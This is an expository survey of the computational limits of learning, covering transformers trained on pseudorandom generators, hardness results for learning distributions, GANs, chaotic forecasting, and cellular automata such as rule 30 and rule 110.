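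They also tested a generator that outputs only the top bits of a congruential state, without scrambling them. When it output a single bit of a 16-bit state, the model predicted the 256th bit with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The preceding 255 bits carry enough information for this, since the unknown state, multiplier and increment total only 45 bits.

For the scrambled generators, 90% accuracy required a context of about $\tfrac12\sqrt m$ numbers, which is 128 for a 16-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest tested.

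Ordinary training failed on generators with states of 20 bits or more. After 75,000 steps of 512 sequences each, the loss for the 20-bit generator was still high and the model predicted the 640th number correctly only 4% of the time. Starting from a model trained on 18-bit states removed the long plateau, and mixing in data from the smaller generator, about 1% at first and then decreasing, helped further. The architecture and the number of steps on the 20-bit task were the same, so the flat loss curve did not show that the data were unlearnable or the model too small, even though coin flips would also have produced a flat curve.

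The embeddings suggest why the smaller generators help. In the model for 16-bit states, numbers cluster by the lengths of the runs of zeros in their binary form. The last bit is treated as next to the first, so rotating a number's bits leaves it in the same cluster. This matches the generator's rotation step. The same grouping appears with larger states, so a model that starts with it doesn't have to learn it again.

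### Statistical tests and the NumPy generator

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, is of the same scrambled type but has a 128-bit state and 64-bit outputs. If the context requirement continued to grow as $\tfrac12\sqrt m$, a transformer would need $2^{63}$ numbers to predict it, or about 74 exabytes of data. This is a long extrapolation from the experiments, which used states of 14 to 22 bits, but it shows how much smaller those generators are than the one people use.

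The tested generators also have too little state to pass BigCrush, a large battery of the strictest statistical tests. Tao and Barkeshli report that permuted generators can pass it with 49 bits of state or fewer, and that plain congruential generators can with 88.

In 2020, Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues used ordinary cryptanalysis to break the 128-bit generator. Their attack recovers the generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time, which a thousand processors could complete in a day. It requires the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling rule, which are public in NumPy's code. A generator can therefore pass every test in a standard battery and still not be pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense.

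The Mersenne Twister, another common generator, has a similar weakness. It has 19,937 bits of state, and every bit it outputs is the parity of a known set of those bits. Gaussian elimination can recover the state from a little over 600 outputs of 32 bits each. Li and Zeng (2025), in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation*, proved that a transformer with 17 layers can compute the Mersenne Twister if it writes out intermediate steps. They also trained transformers on its output and reached nearly perfect accuracy, but they measured accuracy on the training sets themselves, which had at most 4,096 sequences and which a large model could memorize. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find them from the generator's output alone.

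## Generating, evaluating and predicting a distribution

Most hardness results for learning concern a rule that labels inputs, but a language model learns a probability distribution over whole sequences. Learning a distribution can mean being able to generate new samples from it, compute the probability of a given sequence, or predict each symbol from the earlier ones. A program that predicts each symbol's probabilities can also generate a sample by drawing one symbol at a time, and compute a sequence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its symbols. A program that can generate samples or compute the probability of a whole sequence can't always be used to predict symbols efficiently.

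### A source that is easy to sample and hard to evaluate

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of polynomial-size circuit. A generator turns random bits into a sample from a distribution, and an evaluator takes a string and outputs its probability under that distribution.

One source has an efficient generator but probably no efficient evaluator. The generator flips a hidden coin $x_i$ for each of $n$ variables and another coin $z_{ij}$ for each pair. For every pair, it prints $z_{ij}$ and the value of "$z_{ij}$ or $x_i$ or $x_j$".

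Suppose there are three variables. The source prints $z_{12} = 0$, $z_{23} = 0$ and $z_{13} = 1$, and all three ORs come out as 1. These $z$ values have probability 1/8. The OR for the pair 1, 3 is automatically 1 because $z_{13} = 1$, while the other two require "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy both conditions, so the string has probability $1/8 \times 5/8 = 5/64$. In general, computing such a probability means counting the solutions to a list of conditions, and the printed string can encode any list of this type. This counting problem is as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

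A fast learner can still recover the whole circuit from samples. An OR of $k$ random bits is 0 with probability $2^{-k}$, and several ORs are all 0 with probability $2^{-u}$, where $u$ is the number of different bits that feed them. If two ORs with three inputs each are both 0 in 1/16 of the samples, they have four different inputs in total, so they must share two. Comparing small groups of ORs in this way reveals all the connections. The learner then has an exact copy of the generating process, but no efficient way to compute that copy's log loss on every string.

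### A noisy parity inside a small automaton

A probabilistic automaton has a finite number of internal states. At each step it outputs a random bit, with probabilities that depend on its state, and the bit determines the next state. Kearns and colleagues encoded the problem of learning parity with noise in such an automaton.

Suppose the automaton prints 100 fair coin flips and then the parity of a hidden set of them, with a 25% chance of error. It needs two tracks of states, one for when the running total of the bits in the hidden set is even and one for when it is odd. It switches tracks whenever it prints a 1 at a position in the set. After the flips, it prints 0 from the even track or 1 from the odd track, subject to the 25% chance of error. About 200 states are enough. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random among hidden states and prints a symbol at each step, can produce the same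 strings.

Anyone who has the automaton can track its state and predict as well as possible, but a learner who has only the strings must find the hidden set. A good evaluator would reveal the parity over the hidden set for any 100 bits, because it would give a higher probability to the string with the correct final bit. If learning parity with noise is hard, no efficient learner can find such an evaluator.

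However, the failure adds very little log loss. The source has an entropy of 100.81 bits per string, which is the lowest possible loss. A fair-coin model, which uses no information about the hidden set, has a loss of 101 bits, less than 0.2% higher.

The proof doesn't rule out learning a generator for these strings. A generator would only supply more noisy examples, and the learner already has plenty. For more complex sources, Kearns and colleagues showed that one-way functions make both kinds of learning infeasible. Their source outputs a random input and a pseudorandom function's value at that input. A good generator would have to output correct pairs for inputs the learner never saw, which no efficient program can do without the key.

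### Learning to sample without learning to predict

Kearns and colleagues also built a source for which a fast learner can find a generator but not an evaluator. The source uses a public number $N$, the product of two secret primes. With probability $r$ it outputs a random square modulo $N$, and otherwise it outputs a random square times a fixed, suitably chosen non-square. Without the primes, no known efficient algorithm can distinguish the two kinds of output.

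The learner stores the old samples and makes each new one by multiplying a randomly chosen old one by a random square. The product is a square exactly when the old sample is. For example, 5 is not a square modulo 21, and neither is $5 \cdot 4 = 20$. The new samples therefore have nearly the right proportions of squares and non-squares, although the learner never finds out what $r$ is. If $r$ is 90%, every evaluator the learner can find has an excess loss of about 0.53 bits per number.

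This generator contains the entire sample. Kearns and colleagues conjecture that every efficient learner for the source needs a hypothesis whose length grows as some power of the required accuracy. If they are right, the equivalence between efficient learning and compression, which holds for labeled examples, fails for generators.

Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* describes distributions with the opposite gap, where a fast learner can find an evaluator but not a generator. Xiao, in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, proved that if PAC learning is hard on inputs from an efficient sampler, then learning a generator is also hard, so learning to sample does not easily avoid the earlier hardness results.

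### Prediction from a short window

The parity automaton suggests that a low average loss may require little knowledge of a source. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a general theorem of this kind. Let $I$ be the mutual information between past and future, which is the number of bits by which knowing the whole past lowers the expected log loss on the whole future. The best predictor that sees only the last $\ell$ symbols has an average excess loss of at most

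$$\frac{I}{\ell}$$

bits per symbol, compared with a predictor that knows the source and its entire past. A window of $I/\varepsilon$ symbols therefore brings the average excess down to $\varepsilon$.

To prove this, we divide the sequence into blocks of $\ell$ symbols and consider a predictor that discards its history at the start of each block. This adds at most $I$ bits to its loss on each block, because the past contains only $I$ bits of information about the entire future. The predictor with a window does at least as well, because its window always reaches back at least to the start of the current block.

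In a hidden Markov model with $n$ states, the past affects the future only through the current state. Specifying the state takes at most $\log n$ bits, so $I \le \log n$. With 1,024 states, $I$ is at most 10 bits. The average excess is then at most 0.1 bits per symbol with a window of 100 symbols, and at most 0.01 with a window of 1,000.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how long the source's earlier states influence its later ones. In one of Sharan and colleagues' examples, that influence never fades, because the source cycles through its $n$ states and prints the same $n$-bit string over and over. If the string is 1,024 random bits, a given run of 20 bits has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing anywhere else in the cycle, so the last 20 bits nearly always determine the next one.

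A predictor can do without tracking the hidden state because any state that strongly affects the next few symbols is revealed by them, and they soon enter the window. If the state affects only a few distant symbols, ignoring it adds little to the average loss. Suppose a source outputs 990 coin flips, repeats the first 10 of them and starts again with new flips. A predictor with a window of 900 symbols no longer sees the original 10 flips when they are repeated, so it can only guess them. Its average excess loss is only 0.01 bits per symbol, close to the theorem's bound of 10/900.

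Sharan and colleagues cite an earlier result that matching the optimal predictor exactly can require memory exponential in $I$. They conclude that average error is a poor measure when long-range dependencies matter, and suggest testing predictors only at selected steps or giving more weight to rare symbols.

### The data a short window needs

A predictor with a window of 100 bits has up to $2^{100}$ different contexts to learn about. Skórski (2026), in *Learning Finite-Memory Binary Sources*, calculated how much data it takes to estimate every next-bit probability of a source that depends on its last $d$ bits. If no probability differs from 1/2 by more than $b$, where $b$ is below 0.3, the amount grows as

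$$\left(\tfrac12 - b\right)^{-d}.$$

Even for $d = 8$, a million bits cannot determine all the probabilities to better than about 4.5% relative error.

A hidden Markov model with $n$ states and $d$ possible symbols has only about $n^2 + nd$ parameters. A learner with unlimited time could predict well from a number of samples proportional to that count. With 1,024 states and 1,000 possible symbols, the model has about two million parameters, whereas there are $10^{300}$ possible contexts of 100 symbols.

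Sharan and colleagues proved that efficient learners cannot avoid this kind of growth in general. Under an assumption about random constraint problems, every algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $d$ needs

$$d^{\,\Omega(\log n/\varepsilon)}$$

observations for some hidden Markov models. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, this is what a simple table of frequencies needs.

For sources with only two symbols, the proof uses noisy parities. One parity after every 100 coin flips is not enough, because predicting it as well as possible lowers the average loss by less than 0.01 bits per symbol compared with a fair-coin model. Sharan and colleagues therefore add several parities, each computed from its own hidden subset of the flips. With 10 parities and 4% noise, the best predictions lower the loss by 7.6 bits per group of 110 symbols, or about 0.07 bits per symbol.

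The hidden Markov model now has to keep 10 running totals at once, which takes 215,050 states. In general, a model with $n$ states can keep nearly $\log n$ totals. To make the parities a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the output, the source prints roughly $(\log n)/\varepsilon$ coin flips before them. The learner therefore has to solve a noisy parity problem about as long as the window in the positive result. The fastest known algorithm for such problems takes slightly less than exponential time, so this lower bound is slightly weaker than the one for large alphabets.

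### Whole strings that are easy to score

These lower bounds limit what a learner can find. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) proved that, for some sources, no polynomial-size set of weights gives a next-token model the right probabilities, however much data and computing time go into its training.

Each string in the source is a logical formula followed by values for its variables that make it true. A valid string of length $n$ has weight $3^{-(n+1)}$, so a program can score it quickly by checking that the values satisfy the formula. A program can also sample the source easily by drawing random strings with these weights until it gets a valid one.

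Predicting the first symbol after the formula is much harder. The formula "($A_1$ or not $A_2$ or $A_3$) and ($A_1$ or not $A_4$)" has 11 solutions, and $A_1$ is true in 8 of them, so the next symbol is 1 with probability 8/11. For a long formula, a next-token model would have to do the equivalent of this count without seeing the solution that follows.

Even determining whether the next symbol can be 1 is enough to solve any satisfiability problem. We can add "or $A$ is false" to each condition in any list, where $A$ is a new variable that comes first. The new list always has a solution, because setting $A$ to false satisfies every condition. It has a solution with $A$ true if and only if the original list has a solution.

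Lin and colleagues assume that fast programs cannot solve all NP problems even with an advice string of polynomial length, which here represents the trained weights. Under this assumption, every polynomial-size next-token model either gives some invalid string a positive probability or gives some valid string zero probability. Another of their theorems rules out approximating the nonzero next-symbol probabilities to within any constant factor.

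The proof concerns the hardest formulas, which may be very rare. In this source, strings of 100 or more symbols have a total weight below $3 \times 10^{-18}$, so a model could fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average loss. Lin and colleagues leave open whether most sets of strings that a fast program can check pose the same problem. If one-way functions exist, the earlier source that prints a generator's output and then its seed is easy to score but hard to predict, even on typical strings.

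Other kinds of model avoid the limit at a cost. An energy-based model scores whole strings but doesn't make the scores add up to 1. A model with hidden steps writes intermediate symbols that are not part of the final string. The table gives Lin and colleagues' comparison:

| Model | Polynomial-size weights | Fast scoring | Fast sampling | Sets of valid strings it can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
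| Next-token model | yes | yes | yes | some, but not all, that a fast program can check |
| Energy-based model | yes | yes | not in general | all that a fast program can check |
| Next-token model with hidden steps | yes | not in general | yes | all sets in NP |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any |

A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering is a model with hidden steps. It can sample an answer quickly, but the answer's exact probability is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it.

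Lin and colleagues also tried a compromise on real text, multiplying an ordinary language model's probability for each string by a learned score for the whole string. This lowered the loss slightly on all three data sets, with two architectures.

### Samples that fool every efficient test

A generative adversarial network (GAN) doesn't need to compute probabilities. Its generator network turns random numbers into samples, and its discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real data. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can't tell the difference. If no discriminator of feasible size can, has the generator learned the real distribution?

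Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, proved that a generative network can fool discriminators without having learned the target distribution, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. Each output bit of a local pseudorandom generator depends on so few seed bits that a ReLU network of constant depth can compute it. No polynomial-size discriminator whose output changes at a limited rate can tell this network's samples from the target, but the two distributions are far apart in Wasserstein distance, the average distance samples must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

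A generator with a 50-bit seed has at most $2^{50}$ different outputs, so its distribution is far from a target of 200 random bits. At least 97% of the target's strings differ from every one of the generator's outputs in more than 40 places. Its distribution also gives nearly every target string probability zero, so its log loss is infinite.

Chen and colleagues tested a generator of this size. Each output bit was the exclusive-or of three seed bits and the AND of two others. They trained discriminators with one to four hidden layers, and none could distinguish the output from random bits. A computer could do so by searching all $2^{50}$ seeds, so the experiment shows only that these networks failed.

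The theorem also covers continuous data, including cases where the target is the output of certain random networks. The proof combines groups of pseudorandom bits into binary fractions and passes them through the network that defines the target.

Chen and colleagues think ordinary GAN training is unlikely to produce such a generator. They also suggest that Wasserstein distance may be too strict a standard, because samples that pass every efficient test should be good enough for any efficient use. But proving without assumptions that a generator passes even a limited class of tests would be very difficult. They showed that proving this for constant-depth discriminators only slightly larger than linear size would settle a long-standing question about the power of circuits.

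## Chaos and computational irreducibility

Cryptographers design generators to look random, but simple physical laws can also produce random-looking data, for two reasons. In a chaotic system, the forecaster lacks information, because tiny unmeasured details of the starting state soon have large effects, and extra computing time can't make up for the missing details. In a computationally irreducible system, the forecaster may know the starting state exactly, but working out a later state takes about as long as letting the system run, so prediction is still possible with enough computing time.

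### The prediction horizon

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, is the standard example of chaos. It has three variables:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot y = x(28-z)-y, \qquad \dot z = xy-\tfrac83 z.$$

Its path circles around one of two lobes, which together look like a butterfly's wings, and switches between them at irregular times. If two paths start a small distance $\delta_0$ apart, their distance after time $t$ is on average about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$, until they are as far apart as the butterfly allows. The rate $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. A forecaster who tolerates an error of $\Delta$ can therefore see ahead for a time

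$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

*Rollout Scheduling for Chaotic Neural ODEs* (Nayanananda and Xie, 2026) estimates $\lambda$ at 0.907 for this system. Errors therefore grow by a factor of $e$ every 1.1 time units, the Lyapunov time. If the forecaster knows the starting state to within 0.001 and tolerates an error of 1, the horizon is 7.6 time units. Each further correct decimal digit adds $\ln 10/0.907$, or about 2.5 time units, so a forecast of 100 time units needs about 40 correct decimals.

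An imperfect model has a limited horizon even if it starts from the exact state. *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) considers a model that predicts one short step at a time. If each step multiplies the existing error by $L$ and adds a new error of up to $\varepsilon$, the total after $n$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{n-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}.$$

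For the Lorenz system with time steps of 0.01, errors grow by a factor $L$ of about 1.009 per step. A model with a one-step error of $10^{-4}$ can forecast 2.6 time units ahead before its error exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. Making the model a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only 7.5 time units.

Chaos doesn't make the calculation itself hard. A longer forecast needs more digits of precision and more steps, but with a suitable numerical method the work grows only polynomially with the length of the forecast.

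### Pesin's relation

The loss of digits also has an exact meaning in bits. Suppose an instrument records the state of a chaotic system over and over, always to the same fine precision. The record's entropy rate is the average number of new bits per time unit that nobody could have predicted from the earlier readings. Pesin's relation states that, in the limit of fine precision, this rate is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents:

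$$h = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{\lambda_i>0}\lambda_i \ \text{ bits per time unit}.$$

It holds under some regularity conditions on the system's long-run behavior. The Lorenz system has one positive exponent, which gives a rate of about 1.31 bits per time unit. Over 2.54 time units this is 3.32 bits, the information in one decimal digit.

The uncertainty from the missing digits of the starting state is true Shannon entropy, unlike the apparent randomness of a pseudorandom generator's output. Even a predictor with unlimited computing time would have the resulting loss, because those digits are not in its data.

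A computer simulation is different, since it stores only finitely many digits. If it uses three 64-bit numbers, the starting state has at most 192 bits of entropy, and so does the entire record. The simulation can produce 1.31 new bits per time unit for at most 147 time units. After that, a predictor with unlimited time could in principle work out the starting state and predict everything else, as it could with the seed of a generator. (This doesn't make the simulation a secure generator, because a fast method might also find the state.)

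### Neural forecasts and long-run statistics

A forecaster who has lost track of the exact state can still know how often the system visits each region. This long-run distribution is called the invariant measure, and for the Lorenz system it is shaped like a butterfly.

Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the Lorenz system 30 Lyapunov times ahead from a starting state given to 10 bits of precision, which is enough to predict only about seven Lyapunov times ahead. The model's loss was nearly the same as that of a second model that never saw the starting state, but the first model's samples approximately reproduced the butterfly shape of the Lorenz attractor. This shape isn't obvious from the equations, and researchers usually have to simulate the system to find it.

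Nayanananda and Xie trained neural ODEs, networks that learn a system's rate of change and then integrate it step by step. On the Lorenz system, most of their training schedules produced forecasts that lasted 4 to 4.7 Lyapunov times before the typical error exceeded 0.3 standard deviations. Chaos can also interfere with training. When the length of each training forecast depended on local instability, raising the maximum length from half a Lyapunov time to two made the final gradient about 200 times larger and shortened the useful forecast from 4.7 Lyapunov times to 2.

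Good short forecasts don't guarantee the right long-run behavior. Nayanananda and Xie also tested the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable flame fronts. Most of their networks gave useful short forecasts, but every long run eventually failed, with values far outside the system's normal range. *Position* (2026) found that typical time-series models either diverge in the long run or settle into a flat line. It also urges caution about claims to forecast noisy chaotic systems more than one Lyapunov time ahead. By the horizon formula, a forecast lasts only 0.7 Lyapunov times when the measurement noise is half the tolerated error, but 2.3 when the noise is a tenth of that error.

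Other networks do reproduce the statistics. The model in *A Hybridizable Neural Time Integrator for Stable Autoregressive Forecasting* (2026) lost the exact Lorenz path after about one Lyapunov time, but it stayed on the butterfly-shaped attractor for hundreds more and switched between the lobes at intervals with the correct distribution. Noise in the training data makes the statistics harder to reproduce. In *Watch your neighbors* (2026), ordinary training produced a less accurate invariant measure as the noise grew, and methods that compare whole groups of states reduced this error.

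Chiang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Physics is the Best Teacher*, tested whether a network can learn a system's law from data on its paths alone. Their networks jump ahead by any requested time in a single evaluation. A network can fit all the jumps in its training data without its predictions following from any one differential equation. For example, one jump of two time units might give a different result from two jumps of one unit each. Across five chaotic systems, networks trained only on data had an average relative error of 0.46 after five Lyapunov times. Penalizing inconsistent jumps hardly changed the error, but also training on the true equations reduced it to 0.28 and improved the long-run statistics.

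Some networks can forecast systems they never trained on. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, varied and coupled 129 known chaotic systems to produce about 20,000 new ones. They trained a transformer on simulations of the new systems, and it forecast about 9,300 unseen systems from a stretch of their past more accurately than general time-series models, most of which were at least as large. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, describe a much smaller network that reproduces the long-run behavior of new systems, also from a stretch of their past.

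### Systems without shortcuts

Cellular automata show how a system can be hard to predict even when no information is missing. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell gets a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. These three values form one of eight possible neighborhoods, and a rule assigns a new value to each neighborhood, so there are $2^8 = 256$ rules. A rule's number, written as eight binary digits, lists the new values for the neighborhoods from 111 down to 000.

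A cell's value after $t$ steps depends on $2t+1$ starting cells, and finding it step by step takes $t^2$ updates. Some rules have a shortcut, such as rule 90, in which a cell's new value is the exclusive-or of its two neighbors. After $2^{20}$ steps, each cell is the exclusive-or of the two starting cells $2^{20}$ places to its left and right, so one operation replaces about a trillion updates.

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld write in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that Wolfram suggested such systems in nature are "at the root of our apparent inability to model and understand complex systems".

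Computational irreducibility means that no method is *much* faster than simulation. The definition has to allow small speedups because, for any rule, a table of all $2^{24}$ patterns of 24 cells can give the middle 8 cells eight steps later, which lets a program advance eight steps at a time.

The best evidence for computational irreducibility comes from rule 110, under which a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbor is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both neighbors are 1. Matthew Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) gives a procedure that translates any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a starting row on which rule 110 carries out the machine's computation. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that this simulation takes only polynomially longer than the original computation. Predicting $t$ steps of rule 110 is therefore P-complete, as *The complexity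 of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains, which means that every problem with a polynomial-time algorithm reduces to it.

P-completeness makes a fast parallel shortcut unlikely. If polynomially many processors could predict rule 110 in a time that grows only like a power of $\log t$, they could solve every polynomial-time problem that quickly. That would mean P = NC, which most complexity theorists believe is false but nobody has disproved. P-completeness rules out only very large parallel speedups, and only if P ≠ NC, so *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from the universality of rule 110 that prediction requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". Nothing proved so far excludes a method that takes $t^{1.5}$ operations on one processor instead of $t^2$. The P-completeness result is also about the hardest starting rows, so typical ones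 could be easier.

*Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* proves similar results for two automata in which each cell takes the majority state of its neighborhood. Wolfram's broader claim about complex systems in nature remains a conjecture.

Irreducibility is also a much weaker obstacle than pseudorandomness. A predictor that knows the starting row can predict rule 110 perfectly in polynomial time by running it, so it has loss only if it has less time than the simulation needs.

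### Breaking the rule 30 cipher

Rule 30 produces more random-looking output than rule 110. It sets each cell to

$$\text{left XOR (center OR right)}.$$

When rule 30 starts from a single 1 in a row of zeros, the middle cell takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on. On the website of his book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that most rule 30 sequences appear "completely random with respect to all of the methods of perception and analysis" he has discussed up to that point. Still, the sequence from a single 1 has no secret, since anyone can compute it.

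Wolfram made a cipher from rule 30 in which the cells form a ring, the secret starting row is the key, and the successive values of one cell are the output. He suggested a ring of 127 cells. According to Wolfram Science, several people, including the physicist Richard Feynman, tried and failed to break the cipher in the 1980s.

Meier and Staffelbach, in *Analysis of Pseudo Random Sequences Generated by Cellular Automata*, found an attack in 1991. It uses the fact that we can solve the rule for the left neighbor:

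$$\text{left} = \text{new center XOR (center OR right)}.$$

Anyone who knows the successive values of two adjacent cells can therefore work out the cell to their left, then the next one, and so on around the ring. Suppose a ring of five cells outputs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and the cell to the right of the output takes the values 1, 1, 1, 0. The formula gives 1, 0, 1, 0 for the cell on the left, and applying it to each next cell recovers the starting row 01011.

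The attacker sees the output but not its right neighbor. He guesses the starting values to the right at random and runs the rule forwards to get the neighbor's values. He then works backwards to a full starting row and checks whether it reproduces the output. This takes surprisingly few guesses, because changes on the right travel slowly to the left and many wrong guesses still give the correct neighbor. For 17 cells, an output is compatible with only about 42 of the 131,072 possible neighbor sequences on average.

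For 200 cells, the attack took about 23,000 guesses on average for the easier half of the keys, so those 200-bit keys provided only about 14.5 bits of security. For 130 cells, close to the number Wolfram suggested, it took about 1,600 guesses. Meier and Staffelbach estimated that a secure version would need about 1,000 cells.

The attack shows that irreducibility, even if rule 30 has it, isn't enough to make a generator secure, because finding a hidden starting row is a different problem from predicting how a known row will evolve. It doesn't show that rule 30 has a shortcut for running forwards.

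### Coarse descriptions

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main reply to Wolfram is that physicists seldom need to know the state of every cell. Their method replaces each block of neighboring cells with a single coarse cell. It works if the coarse cells follow their own rule, so that running the original automaton and then grouping its cells gives the same result as grouping the cells first and then running the coarse automaton. Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from rules that quickly die out to rules with complex behavior. Some automata thought to be irreducible had predictable coarse versions.

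Rule 146 is a simple case that produces irregular patterns. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 only if its neighborhood is 111, 100 or 001. Let a coarse cell be 1 if a block of three cells is 111, and 0 otherwise. Checking the possible neighborhoods shows that 111 can arise only from 11111, so a block is 111 after three steps exactly when it and both neighboring blocks were 111 before. The coarse cells therefore follow rule 128, with one coarse step for every three original steps. Rule 128 is easy to predict, because a cell is 1 after $t$ coarse steps only if all $2t+1$ coarse cells centered on it started as 1.

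But this description leaves out nearly everything. If the starting cells are coin flips, a coarse cell is 1 with probability 1/512 after one coarse step and 1/32,768 after two, so the forecast is almost always 0. An even more trivial example comes from Rule 110, where the pattern 01010 can never appear after the first step because no row produces it. A coarse cell that records only whether a block is 01010 therefore stays at 0.

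The reply therefore counters the claim that irreducible systems are unpredictable in every respect. A coarse description doesn't lower the log loss of a predictor that has to forecast each cell, and how useful it is depends on whether it keeps the quantities people care about. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* examines whether even systems with undecidable questions can have coarse versions without such questions. Even if they can, the questions about the original cells would remain undecidable.

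### Networks trained on rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. They used three rules and models with up to nine layers:

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity (model content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly to the optimum | low | low |
| 30 | makes no progress | maximal | almost none |
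| 54 | keeps falling slowly with more computing | medium | high |

Rule 15 has an obvious shortcut. At each step, every cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's value. After 48 steps, an even number of reversals have cancelled out, so the final row is a shifted copy of the first.

For rule 30, the models did no better than on coin flips, although the starting row determines the answer and direct simulation takes only 3,072 cell updates. This limit applies to these networks and their training, not to all fast programs. In another experiment, a transformer learned to predict eight steps of rule 30 almost perfectly. As with the permuted generators, the flat loss curve alone doesn't show whether the networks were too small or the training failed.

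Rule 54 produces small patterns that move along the row and collide. A network that cannot simulate every step can still predict part of the final row if it learns the patterns, their speeds and the results of collisions. None of these appear in the eight-entry table that defines the rule. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the models learned such regularities, which would explain their high epiplexity.

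A follow-up experiment extended the task to 64 steps and added looped models, which write out intermediate rows before the final one. The model with 16 loops writes every fourth row, so it advances only four steps at a time. With little compute, it did worse than a model that predicted the final row directly. The direct model improved with more compute, and its epiplexity rose at first. Above a certain compute budget, the looped model suddenly became the better choice, and the total description length and the epiplexity both dropped sharply. Models with 2, 4 or 8 loops never had an advantage.

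According to Finzi and colleagues, the likely explanation is that the looped model had learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly. The measurements support this indirectly, since they show a shorter description but not the computation inside the network. Training data that included the correct intermediate rows also helped the looped model, as in the parity experiments with written steps.

If the explanation is right, the models that predicted moderately well contained many facts about moving patterns, and only a model with enough computing time to run the simulation contained something close to the generating process. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be rare for natural data, where simulating the source step by step is usually infeasible and more computation tends to reveal more structure.

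## Whether hardness results apply to natural data

Even if one-way functions exist, the hardness theorems may have little to do with the data that people train models on, because cryptographers design their functions to be hard to predict and nobody designed English or photographs that way. A class of functions counts as hard to learn if every efficient algorithm fails on some function in it, no matter how many easy ones it contains. The functions that describe natural data could therefore be easy to learn even if they belong to a hard class.

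### Worst cases, typical cases and actual data

In worst-case hardness, an adversary who knows the learner picks both the function and the inputs, as in the definition of PAC learning.

A learning problem is hard on average if every efficient learner fails on a typical draw from fixed probability distributions over functions and inputs. Pseudorandom functions are hard in this sense, which is stronger than worst-case hardness, because any efficient learner fails for nearly every random key. However, their hardness depends on a distribution that a cryptographer chose.

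The definitions of pseudorandomness and cryptographic hardness don't apply to a single existing source, such as the English text on the web, because for any one function, some efficient algorithm has that function built in and can output it without looking at the data. Calling a natural source hard can only mean that people who don't already know its structure have no feasible way to find it.

The typical case also depends on the collection. There are $2^{2^n}$ functions from $n$ bits to one bit, and describing a typical one takes $2^n$ bits, so nobody could learn it even without cryptography. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) restates David Wolpert's theorem that every learner is right on half of the unseen examples, on average over all possible labelings. Learnable data are thus a tiny minority of all possible data, and there are several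 theories of why natural data would belong to that minority.

### Simple laws and short descriptions

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look for the explanation in physics, where the logarithm of a probability is often a polynomial of low degree, typically between 2 and 4. A polynomial of degree 2 needs 501,501 coefficients to describe the distribution of sound recordings that each consist of 1,000 successive air pressures. If each pressure interacts directly only with its neighbors, a few thousand coefficients are enough. If the same law also holds at every moment, 3 are enough.

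They add that complex data usually arise through a chain of simpler steps, which a deep network can imitate layer by layer. *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, a 2025 thesis, likewise names locality and compositionality as the two key principles behind deep learning.

But rule 30 is local, applies the same law everywhere and builds its output in simple steps, and transformers still learned nothing about its state after 48 steps. The task is hard because the data leaves out the intermediate rows. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick acknowledge that if some variables of a simple system go unrecorded, the distribution of the rest is generally complicated. In the parity experiments, for example, the answer depends on all the bits in the hidden set at once when the running totals are left out. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's argument is also mainly about which functions a small network can express, and much less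 about which ones training can find.

Goldblum and colleagues use a more general measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program. They used trained classifiers to compress the labels of a data set. The compressed data consists of the compressed network, followed by the labels in a code based on its predictions. For 50,000 images in ten equally common classes, a plain list of labels takes 166,096 bits. A network with a loss of 0.5 bits per label and a compressed size of 60,000 bits would reduce the total to 85,000 bits. Random labels could practically never be compressed this much.

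Researchers achieved large savings on two standard labeled image datasets and on most of the tabular datasets they tried. Networks designed for images even generalized to tables of advertising clicks and airline delays after the researchers reshaped the rows into small images.

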